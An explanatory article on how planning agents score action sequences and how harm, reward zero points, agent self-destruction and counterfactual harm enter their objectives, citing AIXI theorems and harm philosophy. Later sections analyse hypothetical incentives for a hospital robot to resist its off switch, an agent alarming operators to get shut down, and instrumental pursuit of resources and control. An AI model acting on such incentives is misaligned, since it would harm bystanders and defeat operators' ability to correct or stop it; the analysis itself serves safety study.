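# Specifying harm in the objectives of planning agents

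## How a planning agent scores candidate action sequences

A planning agent is a robot or program that predicts the results of several courses of action, scores each one, and carries out the one with the best score. Chess programs, some robot arms and some self-driving cars work this way. The score is a number that the designers define. In many systems it is a signed valuation, meaning that it can be positive or negative, and good results add to it while bad ones subtract. A delivery robot that scores plans only by speed will not slow down for a person in its path unless a collision would delay it. The natural remedy is to subtract from the score for harm, but the designers then need to put a number on harm, which is difficult.

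### The planning loop

The agent first uses readings from cameras or other sensors to form a description of its present situation, called the state. This description is usually incomplete. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of how machines learn to act from rewards, describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it.

Next the agent proposes candidate plans, which are action sequences it considers before acting, such as forward, forward, left, stop. It predicts what each plan would lead to using its world model, which takes the current state and the first action and returns a predicted next state. The model then takes that predicted state and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. The agent scores every predicted future, carries out the first action of the best plan, observes the world again and starts over. Engineers call this model-predictive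 control.

Scoring every possible plan is out of the question. With four possible actions and plans of 25 steps there are about a million billion of them. Planners therefore sample, and a common way of sampling is the cross-entropy method, which draws plans at random and then draws more plans like the good ones. The whole loop looks like this:

1. Observe the world and work out the current state.
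2. Choose a starting probability distribution over plans of *H* actions. For continuous actions this is typically a bell curve centred on zero.
3. Draw *N* candidate plans from the distribution.
4. Run each plan through the world model and score the result.
5. Keep the *K* plans with the best scores, known as the elites.
6. Refit the distribution to the elites, so that its centre and spread match theirs.
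7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 a set number of times.
8. Carry out the first action of the best plan, then return to step 1.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) uses 300 samples and 30 elites. On a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the planner repeats the sampling up to 30 times, producing up to 9,000 candidate plans before the agent moves. Planning still takes less than a second because the world model is small. Unlike in step 8, the agent carries out the entire plan, five blocks of five actions, before it plans again. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) runs the same kind of search with a far larger world model of up to 8 billion parameters. In its simulated kitchens, the agent replans after every action. On real robot arms, a round of planning with the largest model takes several seconds, even with the work spread over several processors.

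Maes and colleagues point out that the search can miss the best available plan and performs poorly when the agent has many actions to choose from. If the sampler never draws a less harmful plan, the agent never scores it, however well the designers have written the score.

Choosing how far ahead to plan involves a trade-off. Short plans miss late consequences, but long plans accumulate errors because each prediction builds on earlier ones. According to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026), cross-entropy planning becomes unreliable beyond the point where the world model stops being accurate. Zholus and colleagues encountered this problem when they had a simulated arm reach around a kitchen appliance. With world models trained on two-step predictions, the results were erratic, and smaller models often beat larger ones. When they trained the models on ten-step predictions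 and sharper images, performance rose predictably with training compute.

The cross-entropy method simulates every candidate plan separately from start to finish, although many plans begin with the same actions. Monte Carlo tree search groups its results by these shared openings. *TreeIRL* (2025), a paper on urban driving, illustrates the benefit with a car: if going left keeps ending in simulated collisions, the search should try something else. Each round of the search follows promising actions down the tree, adds a new branch, estimates what would happen from there and passes the result back up the path. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) describes a version in which the tree alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where chance determines what happens next. Such a tree can contain a conditional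 plan, such as carrying on if the doorway stays empty and stopping if someone steps out. A fixed sequence of actions, which Murphy calls an open-loop plan, cannot express that, so the agent has to rely on replanning in time.

### Rewards, costs and returns

A reward is a number for a single step: it says how much taking this action in this state counts for. The return adds up the rewards along a plan, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

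G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H

Here *H* is the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. In Murphy's example, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps earns 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns 0.84, so the discount favours the quicker route. Murphy also interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step.

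Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent uses averages weighted by probability. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. Utility, an older and more general term from economics and decision theory, is a number that measures how good an outcome is. An agent that picks the option with the highest average utility follows the principle of maximum expected utility, and Murphy treats maximising expected reward as one instance of it.

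For a signed valuation in working order, take the planner in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which plays LunarLander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. It looks 25 steps ahead and scores each candidate plan by

score = Σ γᵏ⁻¹ (0.2 × predicted reward at step k − 2.5 × predicted probability that the episode ends at step k)

with γ = 0.97. Raising the predicted probability of an ending by ten percentage points costs a plan 0.25 at that step before discounting, as much as losing 1.25 units of predicted reward. The subtracted term is only a rough stand-in for harm, because an episode of this game ends after a safe landing as well as after a crash, and how an ending ought to compare with carrying on depends on where the zero of the scale lies.

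The discount and the horizon apply to the bad terms just as they do to the good ones. A crash predicted at the twenty-fifth step has a little under half the weight of the same crash at the first step, and a crash at the twenty-sixth is not counted because it falls beyond the horizon. Some planners soften this cut-off by adding an estimate of the value of everything after the plan ends. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, add two such estimates, one for future reward and one for future safety costs.

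Two research traditions use the word "cost" differently. In control theory, as Murphy notes, costs take the place of rewards, and the controller looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. The two formulations are equivalent, because the plan that maximises *R* is always the plan that minimises −*R*. Maes and colleagues keep the candidate plans with the lowest cost, which they define as the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) uses the same search but evaluates plans by total reward. Either system could adopt the other's convention by reversing the sign of its score. An agent's caution therefore depends on what its score includes, not on whether it "minimises cost" or "maximises reward".

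In safe reinforcement learning, cost has a narrower meaning. It is a non-negative number that measures safety violations and is kept separate from the reward. Latyshev and colleagues use the standard framework for this, the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent making a sequence of decisions maximises reward while keeping one or more costs below set limits. Because this kind of cost is not just the reward with its sign reversed, a plan can have both a high reward and a high cost, and the agent needs both figures to choose.

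### A delivery robot with three plans

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicines to a ward along a corridor where patients are walking, and its search has left three candidate plans. The robot can stand still until the corridor clears (Wait), set off slowly and keep well away from everyone (Careful), or drive through at full speed (Fast). The figures below are invented and use the same unit for benefit and harm.

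| Plan | Benefit | Expected harm | Score at harm weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Expected harm is again an average weighted by probability. The 2 for Fast could stand for a bump that is sure to happen and rates 2, or for a one-in-ten chance of an injury that rates 20. The score is the benefit minus the expected harm multiplied by a harm weight, which the designers set. With a weight of 1, the three scores are 0 − 0 = 0, 4 − 1 = 3 and 10 − 2 = 8. Fast scores highest, so the robot carries out the first action of Fast and plans again a moment later.

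### Where harm enters the calculation

In the table, harm is part of a plan's score, so a plan can offset the harm it does with enough benefit. Anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the score. For example, the planner of Maes and colleagues compares only the last predicted state with the goal, so a knock along the way does not affect a plan's score if it leaves no trace in that state.

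Designers can also rule plans out before the agent compares scores. They set a harm limit, the most harm a plan may be predicted to cause and still be allowed. The agent removes every candidate plan that breaks a limit or rule, however large its benefit, and chooses from those that remain, called the permitted set. Latyshev and colleagues write this as a search for the highest predicted reward among the action sequences whose predicted total cost lies below a threshold. They also describe an earlier method, constrained cross-entropy planning, which applies the threshold during the search by letting only plans under the limit join the elites at step 5 of the loop. A harm weight and a harm limit may lead the robot to the same plan or to different ones, depending on the numbers the designers choose for each.

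Scores and limits both depend on predicted harm, so errors in the world model's predictions can make either fail. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, distinguishes errors in the predicted future from errors in how the agent evaluates that future. In one hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has dropped out of view. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the world model predicts a clear path, and the planner selects it. Such a planner can be dangerous even when none of its plans is predicted to break a limit. Raising the harm weight would not help, because the weight multiplies a predicted harm of zero. A planner with accurate predictions can also fail if its cost function is badly chosen.

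Choosing the best of thousands of plans makes prediction errors matter more. Some plans score highly because of a prediction error in their favour, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. Wang and colleagues count this among the main difficulties with planners built on learned models. Zholus and colleagues showed how much the predictions alone can affect a robot arm's behaviour. They varied the size of the world model while keeping the goal, the scoring rule and each robot's planning settings the same. With models of 2 billion parameters or more, the arm kept its gripper closed after grasping an object. With smaller models, it often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Even with the largest model, the arm completed only 27% of the real pick-and-place trials.

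Most of the work of specifying harm goes into choices that the robot's table does not show. To fill in the harm column, someone has to decide what counts as zero harm; the 0 for Wait assumes that standing still hurts nobody. They have to decide whether to count harm to the patients in the corridor, to the patient upstairs who needs the medicine, and perhaps to the robot itself. They also need a baseline, which is the action, policy or state to compare an outcome with. A dose that arrives an hour late harms a patient who would otherwise have had it on time, but not one who would otherwise have had no dose. They have to choose the harm weight too, because no measurement of the corridor determines how much prompt delivery makes up for an injury. Finally, the harm scores depend on the robot's forecasts. If its world model does not include the possibility that a patient steps out of a doorway,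 that patient adds nothing to the expected harm of Fast.

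## What zero means: valuations and harm to the agent itself

The hospital robot's three plans scored 0, 3 and 8. If its designers subtracted 10 from each score, the scores would be −10, −7 and −2, and the robot would still choose Fast by the same margin. The position of zero is therefore arbitrary unless some plans end the agent's run early, for example by sending the robot down a flight of stairs. Most scoring rules add up rewards only until the run ends, which values everything afterwards at zero. An agent therefore loses by its own destruction if it expects positive rewards from continuing, and gains if it expects negative ones.

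### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the designers add a constant *c* to the reward at every step. A plan of *H* steps that used to have the return G now has the return

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴴ⁻¹)

The added term depends only on the plan's length. If every candidate plan has *H* steps, all the scores change by the same amount and their order stays the same. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a university exercise sheet, includes a version of this as a proof exercise. In a task of fixed length, reaching the goal earns +1 and running into the edge of the world earns −1, and students have to show that only the intervals between the rewards matter, not their signs.

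Now suppose the plans differ in length. Each step has a reward of −1, to encourage speed, and a delivery adds 5. The ward is eight steps away, so delivering the medicine scores 5 − 8 = −3. A stairwell is two steps away, and driving into it wrecks the robot and ends the run with a score of −2, so the planner chooses the stairwell. If the designers add 1 to every step's reward, the delivery scores 5, the stairwell scores 0, and the planner chooses the ward. The physical situation is the same, but the choice changes because the longer plan's score rises by 8 and the shorter plan's by only 2.

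The planner would avoid this mistake if it kept scoring steps after the robot was wrecked. A robot that lies at the bottom of the stairs for six more steps loses 1 point for each, so the stairwell plan scores −8. Delivery then scores 5 points higher, whatever constant the designers add.

Designers can add a constant *c* to every reward and still let runs end early, without changing the best policy, if they adjust the last reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a constant shift as a case of reward shaping, which assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged as long as terminal states, the ones that end a run, have a potential of zero. A constant shift breaks this condition because it corresponds to a potential of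 *c*/(γ − 1) in every state, including terminal states, where γ is the discount factor. To restore the condition, designers have to add *c*/(1 − γ) to the last reward instead of *c*. With γ = 0.9 and *c* = −1, the last reward falls by 10 rather than 1, which is the discounted total of losing 1 at that step and at every later step forever.

Simulated walking robots have the same problem. Many simulators end an episode when a two-legged robot loses its balance. If the robot has been accumulating negative rewards until then, falling over quickly is a good strategy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps the optimisation landscape for balancing a pendulum upright, and one local optimum is a controller that lets the episode end early. The usual remedies are a penalty for ending or an "alive bonus" for every step before the end. Early stopping made the problem easier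 to optimise with the bonus and harder without it. According to the paper, earlier work had not stressed the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards.

A test can also miss a bad choice of zero. Some programs that learn by imitating demonstrations wrongly assign a value of zero to terminal states. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to catch them. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A program with a built-in bias toward ending episodes early does well on the −1 task without learning anything, so only the +1 task exposes the bias.

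Designers who infer the reward from human preferences have a similar problem, which more data will not solve. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), adding a constant to the function that such a method learns does not change the likelihood of the observed preferences. The preferences therefore do not determine the constant, even though its value can affect whether ending a task is desirable. One solution is to treat every finished task as continuing forever in a state with zero reward, and to include those steps in the data. Many researchers instead avoid the problem by giving all their tasks the same length.

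### A robot with two exits

The best-known illustration of this is a small grid world in *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a board four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. All other squares carry the same reward, called the living reward here. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to one side or the other with probability 0.1 each. Rewards are not discounted.

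The exits keep their values throughout. Russell and Norvig vary only the living reward, and the best policy changes as follows:

| Living reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| −1.6284 or lower | Head straight for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round rather than the shortcut past the −1 exit |
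| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Take no risk at all, even if this means walking into a wall many times |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. Gao (2021) draws the policies square by square in the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. In the lowest range, the agent follows its starting row to the far corner, then turns into the −1 exit.

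Without slips, the agent could reach the bad exit in four moves from the start and the good one in five. With a living reward of *R*, the bad exit would be worth 4*R* − 1 and the good one 5*R* + 1, so the bad exit would be the better choice when *R* is below −2. Slips complicate the calculation, but the agent still has to weigh the worse outcome of the bad exit against the extra time it takes to reach the good one.

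Raising the living reward affects the choice among these routes just as adding a constant to every reward would, because each route that leaves the board uses exactly one exit, and raising the value of both exits as well would help all such routes equally. The value of being off the board stays at zero in both cases. *Decision Processes*, a section of an online textbook, defines an absorbing state as one in which every action leads back to the same state with zero reward. In Hahsler's *MDP*, which implements the grid world as a program, the reward function returns 0 once the agent has reached an exit.

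If the −1 exit stands for damage to the agent, designers can't tell from the −1 alone whether the penalty is big enough. At one living reward, the penalty makes the agent walk into walls to avoid the exit, but at another it fails to keep the agent out. Gao notes that the policy generally becomes more conservative as conditions improve.

### Death as missing probability

The grid world's zero was written explicitly, but in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found the same effect in AIXI, an agent whose definition does not mention endings. AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of a learner that can cope with any computable environment. It considers every program that might be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists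 can prove things about it.

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can sort these from the rest. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure. Suppose an environment model gives one observation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and allows no others. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, in the sense that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. In general, for a model ν, a history *h* and an action *a*,

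probability of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over every possible next observation *e*, including the reward that comes with it.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave and that always returns the same observation and reward. Martin and colleagues prove that this model is equivalent to one with missing probability if the reward in the death state is 0 (Theorem 5). Every policy then has the same value under both models, because the two sums differ only in the terms for being dead, and those terms are all 0. An agent with missing probability in its model therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although its designers never specified that value.

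The next two theorems concern a simpler agent, AIμ, which knows the true environment from the start. Martin and colleagues assume that it always has at least one action whose value is not zero. An action that leads to certain, immediate death is worth exactly 0. If rewards are bounded and never negative, some other action is worth more, so the agent avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If rewards are bounded and always negative, every other action is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever it has one (Theorem 8). Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard choice in this theory, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it the best.

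Martin and colleagues call this surprising because, in the standard theory, adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change an agent's choices. The exception arises because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values change. Designers can prevent it by adding a death state to the model and choosing its reward, but then they have to decide how bad death is.

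What the agent expects after death also matters. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and asked, among other questions about how it would behave in society, whether it would commit suicide. He thought it probably would if its upbringing had taught it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and probably would not if it had learned to expect the minimum.

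### Surviving danger looks like safety

AIXI does not know the true environment and has to estimate the risk of death from experience, but a living agent has only ever observed its own survival. Martin and colleagues compare two hypotheses: the true, dangerous environment, and a safe version that makes the same predictions but rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, so that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, the dangerous hypothesis becomes less probable relative to the safe one (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, but the agent does not update its estimates after it dies.

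A hypothetical example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to its environment being safe and to it killing the agent with probability 10% at every step, and the second is true. The agent initially estimates the risk at 5% per step. If it survives, its estimate falls to 2.6% after 10 steps and to about 0.05% after 50, although the true risk is still 10%.

AIXI's estimated probability of death on the course it actually takes tends to zero over time, however dangerous the environment is (Theorem 11). The proof requires a computable environment and depends on how AIXI weights programs, so it does not carry over to every agent that averages over hypotheses.

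Caution has the opposite effect. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence to distinguish the dangerous environment from an otherwise identical safe one, so it keeps treating the jump as possibly fatal. It would become sure of its immortality only by taking real risks and surviving them.

This is a problem for protecting an agent with a large penalty for its own destruction. The agent multiplies the penalty by its estimate of the risk, and in these results the estimate shrinks each time the agent survives a danger. A practical robot need not behave this way. The theorems assume that the safe twin is among the agent's hypotheses, and an engineer can exclude it by building in the knowledge that falls break robots. Martin and colleagues also warn that practical agents may behave differently from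 the idealised ones.

### A suicidal agent as a tripwire

Since the range of the rewards sets the strength of the drive to survive, Martin and colleagues suggest using that range as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerously capable. Existing proposals require designers to specify a condition that the system must not violate, but they doubt such a condition would hold up against a sufficiently intelligent system. An agent with negative rewards needs no such condition, because once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it has a reason to do so and would do that instead of improving itself further.

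They call the proposal tentative. They also concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its own run is a significant design challenge.

Negative rewards give the agent a reason to end the run soon, even if doing so causes damage. If starting a fire ends the run one step earlier than pressing the off switch, starting the fire scores higher. An agent that cannot reach its own switch could gain by alarming its operators until they press it.

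It is also unclear whether the tripwire would go off at the right time. The agent acts when it becomes able to destroy itself, which may be before or after it becomes able to threaten people. A robot on wheels could destroy itself by driving down a stairwell on its first day, before it posed any threat. A program with copies on many servers might need a good deal of control over those servers before it could delete every copy, and by then it would already be dangerous.

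### The perilous environment

Theorems 7 and 8 deal with certain death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a small example in which the agent can choose to risk death. At every step in their "perilous" environment, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 is safe and earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the run has a probability of 1/2 of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the first counts for a half and the next for a quarter.

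An agent that always plays safe collects

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always takes the risk receives the reward at step *t* only if it has survived *t* gambles, which has a probability of 1/2ᵗ. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The safe policy is better. Subtracting 3 from both rewards, a step that Wyeth and Hutter do not take, changes them to −2 and −1, which are still 1 apart. The safe policy is then worth −2 × 1 = −2 and the risky one −1 × 1/3 = −1/3, so the risky policy becomes better.

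This can happen even when all rewards are positive. After subtracting *k* from each reward, the safe policy is worth 1 − *k* and the risky one (2 − *k*)/3, and the two are equal at *k* = 1/2. With *k* = 0.75, the rewards are 0.25 and 1.25, and the risky policy is worth about 0.42 while the safe one is worth only 0.25. Theorem 7 still holds, because no single action means certain death. Keeping all rewards above zero stops an agent from choosing certain destruction, but the agent may still risk destruction for a larger reward.

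Adding an explicit death state fixes the example. If that state's reward drops from 0 to −3 along with the other rewards, the risky policy is worth −7/3 and the safe one −2, so the agent chooses the safe policy again.

Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. The probability may be missing only because some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, in which case the agent does not know what comes next. On this interpretation, a semimeasure represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which spreads the missing probability differently over the possible futures.

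To choose an action, the agent then needs a rule for dealing with the whole set. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a way of taking averages when probabilities do not add up. For a quantity *f* that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to ∞

To compute the Choquet integral, the agent takes the probability that its model definitely gives to reaching at least each level *b*, and adds up these probabilities. For these semimeasures, the result equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it is preparing for the worst case. If rewards are never negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the worst future is an endless run of zeros, and the Choquet integral agrees with the death reading.

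In the perilous environment 0 is not a possible reward, so the two readings come apart. The worst future that the agent can imagine is a reward of 1 at every step. A further option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory, is to ignore the hypotheses that have fallen silent and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Applied to the perilous environment, the three treatments of the missing half give these values:

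| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy | Safe policy | Risky, after subtracting 3 | Safe, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −2 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 4/3 | 1 | −5/3 | −2 |
| Ignored, the rest rescaled | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Under the last two treatments, the agent chooses the risky action both before and after the subtraction, so the zero point no longer matters. Even the worst-case rule does not protect the agent, because no possible reward is low enough to make it avoid an unknown future. If action 2 actually destroys the agent half the time, only the death reading with the original rewards makes the agent avoid it.

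Wyeth and Hutter admit that reading the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The main advantage of this reading in their paper is mathematical. Under certain conditions, an algorithm can approximate the resulting values from below, which the death reading does not guarantee under the same conditions if some rewards are negative. They also extend AIXI to goals other than a sum of rewards. There, anyone who keeps the death reading has to explicitly choose a utility for every history that breaks off, instead of relying on an unstated zero.

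### Costs with a floor of zero

Some engineers think a fixed zero is a safeguard. One is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has proposed an architecture for agents that plan by minimising costs. In a reply quoted in the post *Yann LeCun* on the web forum LessWrong, he addressed people who fear that a utility-maximising machine will inevitably get out of control. He wrote that engineers only design machines that minimise costs, and that "Cost functions have a lower bound at zero", so minimising them cannot cause divergence unless the engineers are very stupid.

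A lower bound of zero on cost limits how much an agent can gain by switching plans. If its current plan costs 5, it can gain at most 5, so no plan is infinitely attractive. The grid world with a positive living reward has no such limit, so the agent collects an infinite total by never leaving. The bound also limits how much harm a benefit can outweigh. If the cost includes a term for harm and no other term can fall below zero, a plan with 6 units of weighted harm costs at least 6 and loses to any harmless plan that costs 5.

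A cost floor of zero does not separate minimisers from maximisers. Reversing the sign of a plan's score turns it into a cost, and if the scores have an upper limit, adding that limit gives the cost a floor of zero. The same plan still ranks best, so if the original objective was dangerous, the new one is too. The floor also does not make up for any harm that the cost leaves out.

The LessWrong post objects instead that an agent will often be unable to reach zero cost, because its aims conflict or its resources are limited. More resources and control would help it reduce the remaining cost, just as they would help an agent that maximises utility. This is the instrumental convergence argument, that agents with very different goals have reasons to acquire the same means. How serious the problem is depends on the cost function. Another post, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence”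 has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, calls it an open problem to write down any built-in cost that gives strong reason to expect a highly capable agent of this kind to be controllable or to care about human welfare.

When runs can end early, a minimum cost of zero can make self-destruction optimal, because a cost that is never negative is equivalent to a reward that is never positive. If every step has a positive cost and ending the run has none, Theorem 8 applies, and the agent's destruction achieves the lowest possible cost from that point on. A planner avoids this problem if it scores all its plans over the same number of steps and continues to score a wrecked robot as wrecked. The planner that pushes a T-shaped block does this in effect, because it compares the predicted final state with the goal, and a robot that breaks down halfway leaves the block in the wrong place.

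### Penalties for damage and the off switch

Robots are expensive, so a designer might reasonably count damage to the agent as a harm. Hutter suggested that the reward of a humanoid robot should combine marks from a teacher with the robot's "well-being", for example its battery level and the condition of its body parts. Including well-being in the reward discourages the robot from driving into stairwells, but it can also discourage the robot from letting anyone switch it off.

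Suppose the hospital robot can expect 10 more units of reward from the rest of its shift, and the designers have set the value of a wrecked robot at −20 to make the robot avoid the stairs. A nurse walks towards the off switch. If the robot's world model treats a robot without power as wrecked, being switched off is worth −20, or 30 less than carrying on. This gives the robot a reason to resist its operators. With a harm weight of 1, it would accept almost 30 units of harm to other people to keep the nurse away from the switch.

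The designers can improve on this by separating the two cases, keeping −20 for damage and setting the value of an orderly shutdown at 0. The robot still loses its 10 units of expected reward when the nurse presses the switch, so it has a reason to prevent that, though a weaker one. Researchers call this the shutdown problem, and Martin and colleagues mention it as an application of their theorems but don't attempt a full analysis. If the designers lower all the rewards until the rest of the shift is worth less than 0, the robot no longer has a reason to resist, but it now has a reason to get itself switched off.

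The robot has no reason either to resist or to seek shutdown if shutdown is assigned the same value the robot expects from carrying on. That expected value might be 10 at the start of a shift, 2 near the end, and higher again when an urgent delivery comes in, so a single fixed shutdown value cannot match it at all of those times.

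## Harm to a person as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

In the hospital robot's table, the plan Fast had an expected harm of 2, which stood for bumps and injuries to patients in the corridor. To get such a number, the designers have to decide when the robot has harmed someone. A patient who falls as the robot passes might have fallen anyway, so a bad outcome alone does not show that the robot did harm. The most widely accepted definition of harm therefore compares what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened.

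### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers call this definition the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015) defends a version in *Harm* on which an event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not happen, meaning the course of events without it that differs least from the actual one. If the robot knocks over a patient who would otherwise have walked safely to her room, it harms her, and the size of the harm is the difference between how well off she is and how well off she would have been.

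According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, the other prominent definition is the causal account, on which an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings is a difficult case for this account, because having half a jackpot is not a bad state. The comparative account easily counts the theft as harm, since the victim would otherwise have had all the money, but it also has well-known problems.

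One problem is that the account counts failures to benefit as harms. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off without that decision, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Philosophers call this the omission problem. The account would also imply that a delivery robot harms every patient to whom it could have brought a cup of tea but didn't.

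Another problem is pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. Because he would have been dead either way, the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Likewise, it implies that a robot that injures a patient does her no harm if a runaway trolley was about to injure her just as badly.

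Bradley thought these two problems serious enough to recommend giving up the notion of harm. In a 2012 article quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022), he argued that the comparative account faces counterexamples that seem fatal and that no alternative has caught on. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions. Hanna, by contrast, defends the comparative account against both problems. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) responds to five standard objections, including the charge that the account obscures the difference between harming people and merely failing to benefit them.

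The designers of a planner could follow Bradley's advice and score each plan by how well off it leaves people, with no separate score for harm. An injury would then count as a loss of well-being like any other. This would be a mistake only if losses the agent causes should count for more than gains of the same size.

### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a quantity that a program can calculate. They start from a structural causal model, which describes a situation as a set of variables, each a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for factors the model does not list, such as a patient's genes, and their values together determine the value of every variable.

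To find out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, the program

1. uses what did happen to work out which values of the noise are likely,
2. replaces the treatment she had with the alternative, and
3. runs the model again with the same noise.

Because the noise stays the same, the second run is about the same patient and not just a similar one.

Suppose the agent takes action *a* in context *x* and the outcome is *y*. Let ā be the baseline action, Y(ā) the outcome it would have led to, and U the person's utility. The harm is

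h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the baseline might have led to. The maximum turns negative differences into zero, so only the cases in which the person is worse off count. The benefit *b* is the same sum with the two utilities swapped. Before acting, the agent averages both quantities over the outcomes it predicts, and the average of *h* is the counterfactual harm of the action.

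Theorem 1 of the paper connects harm and benefit with ordinary expected utility:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

If a person ends up *d* better off than under the baseline, her benefit is max{0, d} and her harm is max{0, −d}. Benefit minus harm is always *d*, and averaging over all the cases proves the theorem.

An agent that maximises expected utility therefore gives harm a weight of exactly 1, and will do one more unit of harm for anything over one more unit of benefit. To make it more cautious, Richens and colleagues replace the utility with a harm-penalised utility:

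V = U − λh

The parameter λ is the agent's harm aversion. By Theorem 1, maximising the average of V is the same as maximising E[b] − (1 + λ)E[h], so the harm weight is 1 + λ. If the columns in the hospital robot's table measure benefit and harm in this sense, the robot's harm weight of 1 means that λ = 0 and the robot has no harm aversion.

### Choosing what to compare with

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the formula's user, much as a researcher testing a drug must choose what to test it against. They also use this choice to deal with the omission problem. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, the baseline is that she keeps them, so keeping them does no harm. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the baseline is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Likewise, a bystander who fails to treat a patient does no harm, while a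 doctor who neglects a standard treatment may do a great deal.

Pre-emption requires a further choice about which causal paths to include. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. The plain formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues instead hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, so in the comparison she does not steal the clubs and Bob still has them. The direct harm Alice causes is then the whole loss.

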